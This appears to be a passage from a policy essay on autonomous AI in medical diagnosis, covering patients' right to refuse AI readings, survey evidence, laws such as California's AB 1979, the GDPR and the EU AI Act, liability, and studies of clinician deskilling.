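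Hiding the result is difficult when a program clears normal X-rays by itself. A radiologist who opens an X-ray from a list of patients' requests may guess that the program called it normal, because otherwise a person would already have read it. The hospital could avoid this by mixing requested X-rays into the ordinary worklist without marking them. The radiologist should still see the referral, because the program may not have used the man's cough and smoking history. After recording her conclusion, she can compare it with the program's. If the two differ, the man's GP has a reason to order a CT scan.

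A second program may also be less independent than it seems, as the Moscow programs' shared misses showed. Ploug and Holm write that researchers still need to work out what makes one AI opinion independent of another. Until they do, a hospital that offers a program as a second opinion should first test how many of the original program's mistakes the second program catches, and not assume it is independent because a different manufacturer made it.

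### Hard cases

Suppose the man with the cough refuses a program that is more accurate than the hospital's radiologists. In the first Danish chest X-ray study, the program flagged 99.8 per cent of critical findings, while the radiologists' reports identified 93.5 per cent. If one in 20 patients like him had such a finding, refusing the program would raise his risk of a missed one by about three in 1,000. Competent patients may take larger risks than that. Many respondents in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, thought patients should be free to reject AI even when this was unwise. The physician's obligation not to cause unnecessary harm doesn't justify overriding him either, because a competent radiologist's reading is ordinary care. The hospital should tell him about the difference in accuracy and then respect his choice. This could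 change if the gap became so wide that no responsible radiologist would offer to read the X-ray unaided.

His refusal may also lengthen somebody else's wait. The critic's limit applies only when other patients would lose adequate care. A delay of a few minutes doesn't cause that, though a month's delay might for a patient with a tumour. No single refusal causes such a long delay, so a hospital can't fairly tell one patient that his request is the harmful one. It can set rules for everybody, such as ordering all human readings by clinical urgency and warning patients who refuse the program that they may have to wait. If requests still exceeded its capacity, the hospital could justifiably restrict the option until it had more readers.

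When a disease is infectious, a patient's refusal can endanger people who had no say in it. Suppose a man in a crowded hostel has been exposed to tuberculosis and won't let software read his chest X-ray. The critic's limits concern harm to the patient himself, cost and other patients' health care, so none quite fits this case. The other residents need to know whether he has TB, and it makes no difference to them who reads the X-ray. The screening team can respect his objection for the price of one molecular test by offering him a sputum test straight away, which a high score from the program would have led to anyway. If he refuses every test, the dispute is about public health powers, not algorithms.

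The right to refuse an algorithm is weakest in a clinic where no person can read the images. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only where there is a clinically reasonable alternative. A respondent in the PEG-AI survey made the same point, and another asked what would happen if doctors lost the skill to report scans themselves. Such a clinic can still offer a real choice if it can send images to a remote grader, even if the patient has to wait some days. Otherwise, it should tell patients that the choice is between the program and no reading at all. A second program would help a patient who doubts the accuracy of the result, but not one who objects to AI itself.

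Some patients can't exercise the right. Yu mentions people who are unconscious or delirious, and children whose parents may be warier of AI than the children are. In a life-threatening emergency, explaining the options could delay treatment. Yu therefore favours exceptions that vary with the risk over a single consent procedure. Such exceptions are easier to accept if a clinician reviews the result after the emergency.

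### What patients say they want

The survey that Nash and colleagues quote, with 80 per cent support for AI in radiology and 5 per cent for its autonomous use, appears to be a poll that the Royal College of Radiologists published in 2025, although the reference they give is a 2023 journal article. The Royal College of Radiologists' *The Future of AI in Healthcare* presents the poll, and Digital Health's *54% of Brits unaware AI is being used in healthcare, finds survey* (2025) names the pollster as J.L. Partners. Healthcare Management's *Over 40% of patients unaware of how AI is being used* gives the answers of the 1,021 British adults who took part:

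| How respondents wanted radiology to use AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Radiologists use it as a supplementary tool | 39% |
| It works independently and clinicians review the result | 36% |
| It is fully autonomous | 5% |

These add up to 80 per cent, which is probably where the larger figure comes from. If so, that figure includes the 5 per cent who favour autonomy, and the other 75 per cent support AI only with a clinician involved. The respondents were members of the public, not necessarily patients.

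In the same poll, 22 per cent said they would back AI replacing specialist doctors. This is compatible with the 5 per cent result if that question asked people to choose their favourite arrangement from a list, because someone can accept a program as sole reader and still prefer a doctor. Neither figure shows what respondents would choose if they had to wait a month for the radiologist's report but only a minute for the program's.

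Surveys also find that patients support AI much less when no doctor supervises it. In *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow*, patients' average comfort with AI diagnosis was 3.90 with a physician's supervision and 1.64 without it. If the two disagreed, 67 per cent would follow the physician and 3 per cent the AI. Of the 162 people attending hospital for scans who were surveyed in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 78 per cent thought AI would be useful in health care, but respondents strongly opposed letting it make decisions autonomously. In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, all but three focus-group participants would choose a radiology practice that used AI to investigate a suspected serious neurological disease, provided radiologists remained responsible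 for the diagnosis.

In a survey of European radiology society members (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019, *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology*), 55 per cent of respondents thought patients would reject reports from AI alone, and only 12 per cent thought patients would accept them. Fewer than 3 per cent of the members contacted replied, so this is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

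Patients may come to view AI more favourably as they learn more about it. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, 80 per cent of self-described AI experts felt positive about health care facilities that use it to assist diagnosis, compared with 46 per cent of people who knew nothing about it. But this doesn't show that familiarity would make patients accept diagnosis by a program alone, because the question was about AI that assists, and people who choose to learn about AI may have liked it from the start.

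The polls provide some democratic support for a sign-off duty, which is close to what the 36 per cent chose, and at least as much for letting individuals decide. Participants in the focus groups for *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* wanted to be able to opt out of AI and to dispute or correct its recommendations. Offering an alternative on request would satisfy people who want a doctor without delaying those who would rather have the program's answer today.

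### What patients do

Patients' behaviour so far looks very different from their answers. Only one patient opted out of the LungIMPACT trial, but many probably didn't read the posters offering the choice, and a person read every X-ray anyway. In the ACCESS trial, all 81 young people assigned to the software completed their eye examination. But they or their families had already agreed to take part, and the usual alternative was a separate trip to an eye doctor.

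EDITH, the British breast-screening trial, will let up to 700,000 women opt out of having AI read their mammograms. At least one person will read every mammogram, so the opt-out rate will be a poor guide to how many patients would refuse to be cleared by an algorithm alone. Some skin clinics discharge patients on the result of an algorithm, DERM, without a dermatologist's review. These clinics could provide a more useful figure if they told patients that no dermatologist had looked at their photographs and counted how many asked for one to do so.

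## What laws require of clinicians, providers and software makers

British clinics can discharge skin patients on DERM's result alone, but a hospital that let a program clear chest X-rays the same way would break the law. Few legislators were thinking of programs that clear patients without a clinician's review when they wrote the rules that now apply. Most of these rules cover only one kind of test, profession or data, so they protect some patients much better than others.

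| Rule | Duty it comes closest to | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UK radiation regulations | Sign-off | Tests that don't use radiation |
| Italy's AI law | Sign-off | Whether a doctor must look at the image |
| California's AB 1979 | Override | A human reading on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Override | Any right for the patient |
| France's "human guarantee" | Override | Any duty to check the result |
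| GDPR, Article 22 | On-request alternative | Who must respond, and how soon |
| Texas's disclosure rules | None | Any right to a human reading |

None of these rules requires a standing fallback.

### Rules that keep a person reading the test

Britain's Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer, usually an NHS trust, to ensure that somebody records a "clinical evaluation" of each exposure. Only a trained person whom the employer has authorised can do this, so a program can assist but can't issue the report. The regulations exist to prevent needless doses of radiation, and an X-ray that nobody evaluates exposes the patient for no benefit. They cover X-rays, CT scans and mammograms but not MRI scans, ultrasound or photographs of the retina, which don't use ionising radiation. The sign-off duty therefore doesn't apply to an MRI scan for prostate cancer, although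 missing a cancer on that scan can do as much harm as missing a lung tumour on an X-ray.

The person who evaluates an X-ray does not have to be a radiologist. In 2017 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, found that a hospital in Portsmouth had left thousands of chest X-rays to junior doctors who had not been properly trained to read them. Some patients with lung cancer came to harm. Requiring a clinician to sign off on X-rays does little to protect patients unless the employer also provides someone competent to read them.

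The radiation regulations require a person to evaluate each X-ray. Ministers can amend the regulations without a new Act of Parliament, and did so in 2024, but Nash and colleagues still treated the requirement as a barrier in 2026. Britain's medicines and devices regulator set up a national commission on AI in health care in September 2025. The commission's advice could change how Britain approves the software, but hospitals would still have to meet the requirement unless ministers also changed the radiation regulations.

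The United States has a similar federal rule for one test. The Mammography Quality Standards Act requires a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, which is one reason Mitchell Katz can't yet carry out his plan in New York.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 applies to all kinds of tests. It treats AI as support for prevention, diagnosis and treatment, and leaves the decision "always" to medical practitioners. If reporting an X-ray as normal is a decision, the law bars a program from doing it alone. But a hospital might argue that the decision is the GP's choice about what to do next, and that the report only informs it. On that reading, the law would protect the GP's power to override the program but wouldn't require anyone to look at the X-ray.

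### How California's AB 1979 became law

California's legislators started with a bill close to a sign-off duty and ended with one nearer to override. Mia Bonta, a member of the state Assembly, introduced the bill, AB 1979, in February 2026 with the backing of the California Nurses Association, a union. The Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) summarises the March draft, which would have banned health facilities from using AI for any activity that required a licensed professional's judgment. In early April Bonta narrowed the ban to AI that would "replace" such judgment.

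Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) proposed another version. Health facilities would have to ensure that:

- "no clinical decision is based solely on the output" of decision-support software
- a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when "reviewing and approving" a decision based on that output.

The requirement to review and approve every such decision is a sign-off duty. The ban on relying solely on software is weaker, because a GP who considered a program's "normal" report alongside the patient's smoking history would have complied even if nobody had looked at the X-ray.

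Doctors, hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed the bill. The California Medical Association argued that the "replace" wording would effectively ban helpful software even when a physician supervised it. The Advanced Medical Technology Association, which represents device makers, feared a conflict with federal rules for devices such as imaging software that flags abnormalities. The state Chamber of Commerce complained that nobody could tell which outputs counted as a "clinical decision". According to California Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), a coalition of health companies also expected the bill to force them to redesign or disable existing software and create records proving that clinicians had used their own judgment.

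In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, the California Hospital Association's lobbyist, Farouk (2026), objected that the bill's definitions covered almost everything clinicians do with software, including routine alerts and drafts of discharge summaries. He also objected, more convincingly, that the bill made hospitals responsible for something only clinicians can do. A hospital can give a radiologist enough time to read an X-ray, but it can't make her think independently about it. Farouk did exaggerate when he wrote that the bill would prohibit the use of AI, since by then it prohibited relying on AI alone.

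In June, the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) said that medical standards and licensing boards already protect professional judgment. These hold individual clinicians to account, but a licensing board is badly placed to help if a hospital gives its radiologists too little time to disagree with a program's results.

The nurses' union wanted a "human in command", who makes the decision, rather than a "human in the loop", who signs off work done by AI. A 2023 experiment that Bonta cited supports the union's doubts about sign-off. Clinicians using chest X-rays and other information diagnosed 73 per cent of cases correctly without AI, between 76 and 78 per cent with a good program, and 62 per cent with a biased one. Explanations of the program's output didn't prevent the drop. But the result is a poor argument for the April draft, which would also have relied on clinicians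 to review and approve the output.

By July the legislature had deleted both April requirements. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) records that employers would have to take "reasonable steps" to preserve clinicians' ability to use independent judgment. Further amendments followed, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's final position as neutral. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

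### What the final law requires

The signed text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) mainly requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to take reasonable steps so that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes this as a duty to ensure that the provider "exercises" such judgment, but the law requires only that the provider be able to exercise it. A hospital could comply even if its doctors accepted every result without question, provided they had the time, information and authority to disagree.

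The law also bans AI from guiding unlicensed staff through work that requires a licence, and from "independently" performing any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. The April draft had no ban on independent performance. For diagnosis, this ban may be stricter than the deleted rule against relying solely on software. If a program clears the X-ray of the man with the cough and his GP considers the report alongside his history, the GP hasn't relied solely on software, but the program may still have done the radiologist's job independently.

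The ban doesn't list any functions itself, so its effect depends on which ones other laws reserve for licensed people. A program that teaches patients about their illness may be legal if no law requires a licensed person to do that, while a program that diagnoses the illness may not be. The ban applies to providers and not to software makers, so it doesn't directly govern a company that offers an app to someone at home. Another part of AB 1979 requires companies that sell health chatbots to keep medical information confidential, but this doesn't give users a human diagnosis.

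Enforcement is weaker than in earlier drafts. The July version specified penalties for health facilities and clinics. The final version gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over physicians' violations and lets licensing boards seek a court order against unlicensed practice. It keeps other existing remedies, which might include California's general law against unlawful business practices, but sets no penalty of its own for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps.

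### Autonomous eye screening in California

The ban on independent performance raises doubts about autonomous eye-screening software such as IDx-DR. The case against using it in California after 1 January runs as follows:

1. State law reserves diagnosis for licensed people.
2. A program that reports diabetic eye disease without a clinician's reading makes a diagnosis.
3. A clinic may not use AI to perform a reserved function independently.
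4. Therefore a clinic may not use the program in this way.

The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that only a licensed "natural person" may practise medicine in the state, and that AI may not diagnose or treat a patient.

The second premise is open to dispute. A laboratory machine reports a patient's blood sugar without practising medicine, because a doctor decides what the number means. A clinic could claim that the eye program likewise produces a test result and that the doctor who ordered it makes the diagnosis. This claim is more convincing when the program finds disease, because an eye doctor then examines the patient. If the result is negative, the patient is supposed to come back in a year, perhaps without anyone else looking at the photographs. The manufacturer's description of the program as an autonomous diagnostic system also weakens the clinic's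 claim.

Federal authorisation may not protect the clinic. Federal law generally prevents states from adding safety requirements to those the FDA has set for a particular device, but states regulate who may practise medicine. California could argue that AB 1979 governs the clinic's conduct, while the manufacturer could argue that banning the device's authorised use is in effect a requirement for the device. The outcome is uncertain because the FDA authorised IDx-DR through a route for new kinds of devices, and the Supreme Court has most clearly limited claims under state law for devices approved through a stricter route.

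AB 1979 has no exemption for FDA-authorised software. SB 903, a psychotherapy bill that Newsom vetoed on the same day, had one. This suggests that California's legislators knew how to write such an exemption, but it is weak evidence of what they wanted for eye screening, which AB 1979 doesn't mention.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order opposes "cumbersome" regulation of AI (National Law Review, *AI in Psychotherapy*), but it doesn't by itself cancel state laws.

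The new law might also change little. The Medical Board describes the ban on diagnosis by AI as existing law, yet American clinics have been able to use the eye software since 2018. If the board has never regarded the software as practising medicine, it could take the same view under AB 1979. The board could remove much of the doubt by publishing guidance, though a court might disagree with it.

Until then, a cautious clinic could have a licensed specialist read the photographs as well, as the Stanford programme does. The specialist could work remotely, because California allows doctors to diagnose patients without seeing them when that meets the usual standard of care. But patients may have to wait for the result, and the Rwandan trial suggests that some would miss their referral. To reduce this harm, the clinic could refer patients as soon as the program flags them and ask the specialist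 to confirm the result afterwards.

### The vetoed protection for clinicians

A doctor may hesitate to override software if her employer might punish her for it. AB 2575, a California bill by Assembly member Liz Ortega, tried to address this. Its April version required health facilities to tell anyone using decision-support software that they could override it when their judgment or the standard of care called for it. California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) reports that the University of California estimated its compliance costs at about $30 million a year. Most of that was for collecting and auditing technical information about every program, and telling clinicians that they could disagree would have cost very little.

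The legislature dropped the notice before passing the bill. The version sent to Newsom, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have prohibited employers from punishing a worker "based solely on" her decision to override software or rely on it. She would still have had to meet the usual standard of care and follow her employer's policies, except any that required her to accept the software's output.

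In August, the California Hospital Association warned in its letter *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to ignore software and stop hospitals from correcting bad decisions. The concern is reasonable, since overrides can add errors as well as correct them. But the legislature amended the bill three times after the letter, and the final version let a hospital discipline a doctor for poor care, though not merely for disagreeing with a program.

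According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because the "solely based on" test was impractical and the state's labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. An employer could nearly always give a second reason for a dismissal. The final bill didn't require the commissioner to rule on the quality of care, but she would still have had to decide whether an employer who cited poor care was telling the truth.

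AB 1979 may provide some protection instead, because a hospital that punished every override would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to preserve independent judgment. But the law doesn't give punished workers a complaints procedure.

### A person on request

European patients have a better claim to human involvement under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Telling a woman with a tumour that she needs no further tests presumably has such an effect. If a radiologist reads every mammogram that a program flags, the decision to recall a woman isn't solely automated, so the article matters most to women whom the program clears.

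The GDPR allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- a contract with the person requires the decision
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent.

Because mammograms are health data, a hospital also needs either explicit consent or a legal basis in a substantial public interest. If it relies on consent, it must let the woman obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the result. She can also refuse the program beforehand by withholding consent. But consent must be freely given, and she may have little real choice if refusing means waiting several months.

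A country could avoid asking for consent by passing a law that authorises autonomous screening in the public interest. That law would need safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't require them to include a human reading. It also doesn't set a deadline for human intervention or specify the person's qualifications. Guidance from European data-protection authorities calls for somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision, which in breast screening should mean a trained reader rather than a complaints officer.

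In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily, rejecting the argument that only the lender makes the decision. The same reasoning could apply to a program's "normal" report if a GP files it without considering it, even if the hospital argues that the GP made the decision.

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025 but kept restrictions on significant automated decisions that use health data. A skin clinic that discharges patients based on DERM's result must therefore still justify this under data-protection law, even though the radiation regulations don't apply.

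California's AB 1609 requires large businesses that use customer-service chatbots to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes during working hours. Holland & Knight notes that the law exempts hospitals' communications about health care, so Californians could have a clearer right to speak to a person about a faulty product than about a scan result.

### Oversight of the program

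Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output "in any particular situation" and stop the system. Another article requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

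Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires two people to confirm each match made by some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it. The article sets no similar requirement for diagnosis and gives patients no right to a human reading. The Act's separate right to an explanation doesn't cover most diagnostic software, because it applies to a list of uses that leaves out ordinary medical devices.

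None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems the Act lists by use, including those that triage emergency patients. For AI in products that already need outside certification, such as most diagnostic software, the date is 2 August 2028. A product already on sale by then will generally have to comply only if its manufacturer significantly changes the design. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to remove medical devices from the direct scope of these requirements, so the 2028 date may not be final.

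Vara says continuous monitoring can provide human oversight of its mammography program. No radiologist checks each mammogram the program clears, but under the monitoring, a site returns to full human reading if its results deviate too much. This fits the requirement that people be able to stop a system. The Act also gives the approach some support, because it allows oversight to vary with a system's risk and autonomy.

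Monitoring fits the requirement for override less well. A radiologist can't correct a wrong result if she never sees the mammogram. Monitoring can reveal that a program has started to miss many cancers, but not which women's cancers it has missed. Vara's certificate comes under the EU's medical-device rules, not the AI Act, so it doesn't settle the matter.

France's "human guarantee" is weaker than its name suggests. Under the bioethics law of 2021, a health professional who uses a machine-learning device must ensure that the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, learns the result. Professionals must have access to the patient's data and the program's results, and manufacturers must make the program's workings explainable to users. These rules help a doctor who wants to override the program, but the law doesn't oblige her to check its result. French supporters of the guarantee also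 propose that panels of professionals and patients' representatives regularly review samples of a program's work, much like the re-reading that Nash and colleagues suggest.

### Disclosure and insurance rules

Other laws require providers to tell patients about AI but not to offer an alternative. Since January 2026, Texas has required health providers to disclose when they use AI in a patient's care. The patient can then ask for a doctor's reading, but the disclosure rule doesn't oblige anyone to provide one. A separate Texas law from 2025 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates. That is closer to sign-off, but reviewing a written record may not involve reading the X-ray again.

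Since 2025, California has required health providers to label messages that generative AI writes about a patient's medical information, and to explain how to contact a person, with some exceptions. The law covers software that generates text, images or other content, so a program that scores X-rays could fall outside it, even though a wrong score can do far more harm than a badly written message.

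Insurance rules apply later, after a doctor has recommended treatment. BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) reports that California prohibits health insurers from letting software decide whether care is medically necessary. A physician or other licensed professional must make that decision. Senator Becker, who wrote the law, argued in a statement from his office that AI shouldn't have "the final say" on a patient's care.

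This protects a woman whose doctor has requested a cancer operation, but it doesn't help the man with the cough if a program has missed his tumour, because nobody has requested treatment that an insurer could refuse. Several other states have passed similar insurance laws, and the number of these laws can make American patients seem better protected against diagnosis by software than they are.

### Licensing the program

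In May 2026 Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel proposed in *JAMA* that governments license autonomous clinical AI. A licence would allow a program to do some of the work that laws such as AB 1979 reserve for licensed people. Wachter is more doubtful than Emanuel that software will soon be able to manage whole consultations, but both views are compatible with licensing because a regulator could start with narrow tasks.

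FDA authorisation already resembles a licence in some ways, because the FDA specifies what a product is for and which patients it may be used on, based on evidence of its accuracy. But the FDA doesn't decide whether state law lets the product practise medicine. A licence that allowed a product to practise could remove the doubt over eye screening in California, although the state would first have to change the rule that only natural persons may do so.

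A sensible licence would cover a specific version of a program for a specific task. A new version can perform much worse at the old threshold, as one tuberculosis program's did, so a licence based on the earlier version would be a poor guide to the new one's performance. Regulators would also need local results, as an eye program's failures in Moga showed.

Supporters of AB 1979 object that AI has no licence, owes patients no duties and can't face discipline. Licensing AI would answer the first objection and could answer the second by placing duties on the manufacturer. Discipline is harder because suspending a program could stop work at every hospital that uses it, whereas a medical board can suspend one careless doctor while her colleagues keep working. A regulator might then hesitate to act on early signs of trouble. Fines, or limits on the program's use for certain patients, would give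 the regulator milder options.

Licensing a diagnostic program would weaken the case for requiring a clinician to sign off on every result. A government could still require hospitals to offer a human reading to patients who ask for one.

### Who is liable when nobody has looked

Suppose a program clears the X-ray of the man with the cough and his lung cancer is found a year later. No radiologist read the image, so he can't sue one for reading it carelessly. He could sue his GP if a competent GP would have ordered a CT scan despite the program's report. He could sue the hospital if it chose an unsuitable program, set the wrong threshold or ignored signs that the program was failing. He could also claim that the manufacturer sold a defective product.

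A patient must show more than the program's error to win any of these claims. Good radiologists miss tumours too, and a court judges them by whether they met the professional standard. The standard for a program is less clear. A court might compare the program with an average radiologist, with other programs or with the accuracy its manufacturer advertised. A patient whose tumour was among the 1 per cent of abnormalities that a program was expected to miss could struggle to prove a defect under any of these tests.

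In California, a company or hospital that developed, modified or used AI can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The patient must still prove the rest of the case. The EU's new product-liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, make it easier for patients there to prove their case by treating software as a product. Patients have to show that the software was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult.

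The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that manufacturers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' misdiagnoses and insure against it. This seems fair when no doctor has checked the result, because the manufacturer knows most about the program's weaknesses. Hospitals should still bear some of the liability, since they choose the threshold and decide how closely to monitor the program, and a manufacturer can't easily stop them from ignoring its warnings.

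A sign-off duty can shift the blame to the doctor who signs. The hospital or manufacturer could argue that her failure to correct the program was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the link between the original fault and the harm. AB 2575 would have banned this defence, so defendants could not have used it to escape liability entirely. They could still have argued that the doctor shared the blame, to avoid paying for her mistakes. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presented the ban as protection against making health workers scapegoats.

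Newsom's veto leaves the defence available in California, but it may not often succeed, because courts generally reserve it for events that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A hospital that buys software knows, or should know, that busy doctors sometimes accept wrong results.

Fear of a lawsuit also affects how doctors use their power to override an algorithm. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. With no AI involved, 56 per cent sided with the patient. The figure rose to 73 per cent when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, and was 50 per cent when the AI had missed it too. The participants read about an imaginary case and did not deliberate as a jury, but radiologists could reasonably conclude that dismissing a finding that AI has flagged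 is legally risky.

This pressure can protect some patients, because a radiologist who rarely dismisses alarms will rarely dismiss a correct one, but it also leads to more recalls and biopsies for healthy people. After a "normal" result, a GP who accepts the report can cite it in her defence if the patient sues, but one who orders a CT scan for a patient with worrying symptoms takes little legal risk, even if the scan finds nothing. Liability therefore gives doctors more reason to add tests than to cancel them, and the added tests make other patients wait longer for a scanner.

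## Keeping human readers able to take over

Whatever the law requires, a hospital that relies on a program needs people who can read its tests when the program stops working. A plan that names those people can still fail if there are too few of them, if they have lost skill after years of relying on the program, or if they have seen so few normal images that they hesitate to call one normal. A clinic may also depend on the program to take usable images. In the IDx-DR trial, staff who had never photographed an eye relied on the software to tell them whether each picture was good enough. If the software failed, a clinic like that could send its photographs to a remote grader, but its staff might not know which ones to retake before the patient went home.

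### Do doctors lose their skill?

*Deskilling* is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after relying on a program. The best-known evidence on it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would become cancers. Software can mark possible growths in the video. A doctor's *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

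Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it, a fall of six points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so inexperience can't explain the result.

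However, the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with the software, against 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination for more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season could have made a difference.

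The colonoscopies done *with* the software raise the same doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, a lower rate than before they had any software. If the software helps and nothing else had changed, the rate should have risen. The drop wasn't statistically significant after adjustment, so it is only a hint that the patients or the pace of work had changed.

Much of the fall also came from five of the 19 doctors, the women, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2 to 22.4. Doctors with an unusually high rate in one quarter often have a more ordinary one in the next, whether or not they use software. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy didn't fall. In a later exchange of letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors described the study as designed to generate hypotheses,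 which seems right.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and counted the patients in whom a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
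|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software, but they learned little from it. After losing it, they performed at the same level as before they had it, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the software is gone. That would be reassuring if a program left the market for good, but less so in the first week of a breakdown. An average over the whole third phase can't show how the doctors did in their first few days without the software. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest growths, so both results could be right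 if the Polish doctors had become worse only at spotting those. And the margin of error for the experienced Norwegians is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Longer-term evidence comes from a Japanese hospital that installed software in half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 matched patients over three years and found that unaided detection didn't decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved, but over three years doctors can get better for other reasons. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors working without the software found more than twice as many invasive cancers as those working with it. The letter attributes this to the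 software distracting doctors with trivial growths. But the patients weren't randomised, so sicker people may have ended up in the rooms without it. Either way, a hospital that tests its doctors' unaided skill should count serious findings separately, because a steady overall rate can hide a change in them.

After a trial, the US Veterans Health Administration bought AI colonoscopy software for all its facilities, although Jason Dominitz, who led the study, still considers deskilling an open question. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that the adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at the 42 randomly chosen facilities given the software, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 per cent at 97 others.

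If the American gain of about five points and the Polish loss of six both applied to one hospital, its doctors would still find more adenomas overall as long as the software worked more than about 55 per cent of the time. Deskilling is therefore a weak reason to refuse the software, but it is a good reason to prepare for its failure, because the loss would fall on patients examined while the software was down.

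Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, argue that doctors who practise a task less often may be putting their attention to better use elsewhere. They think this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs without the software. They recommend regular practice with the software switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it.

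The doctors in the colonoscopy studies all still examined every patient themselves. A radiologist whose hospital uses autonomous clearance stops seeing the cleared images, and these studies can't show how that affects her skill.

### Losing the sense of normal

Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal X-rays will lose confidence in calling an X-ray normal. They note that some people consider that judgment harder than spotting disease.

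An experiment in Sweden shows how strongly the mix of cases can affect readers. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 old mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years. Nobody told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer.

| | Ordinary screening | List with 50% cancers |
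|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer recalled | 61% | 81% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98% | 67% |

The researchers think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more suspicious without realising it. Other differences may also have contributed, since the original readers were different people, could see each woman's earlier images, and knew that a recall would send a real woman for tests. But the experiment suggests that readers used to abnormal images would raise many false alarms if they suddenly had to read every woman's images. A reader who cleared only 67 per cent of healthy women would recall about 3,300 in every 10,000, compared with 200 at the ordinary rate.

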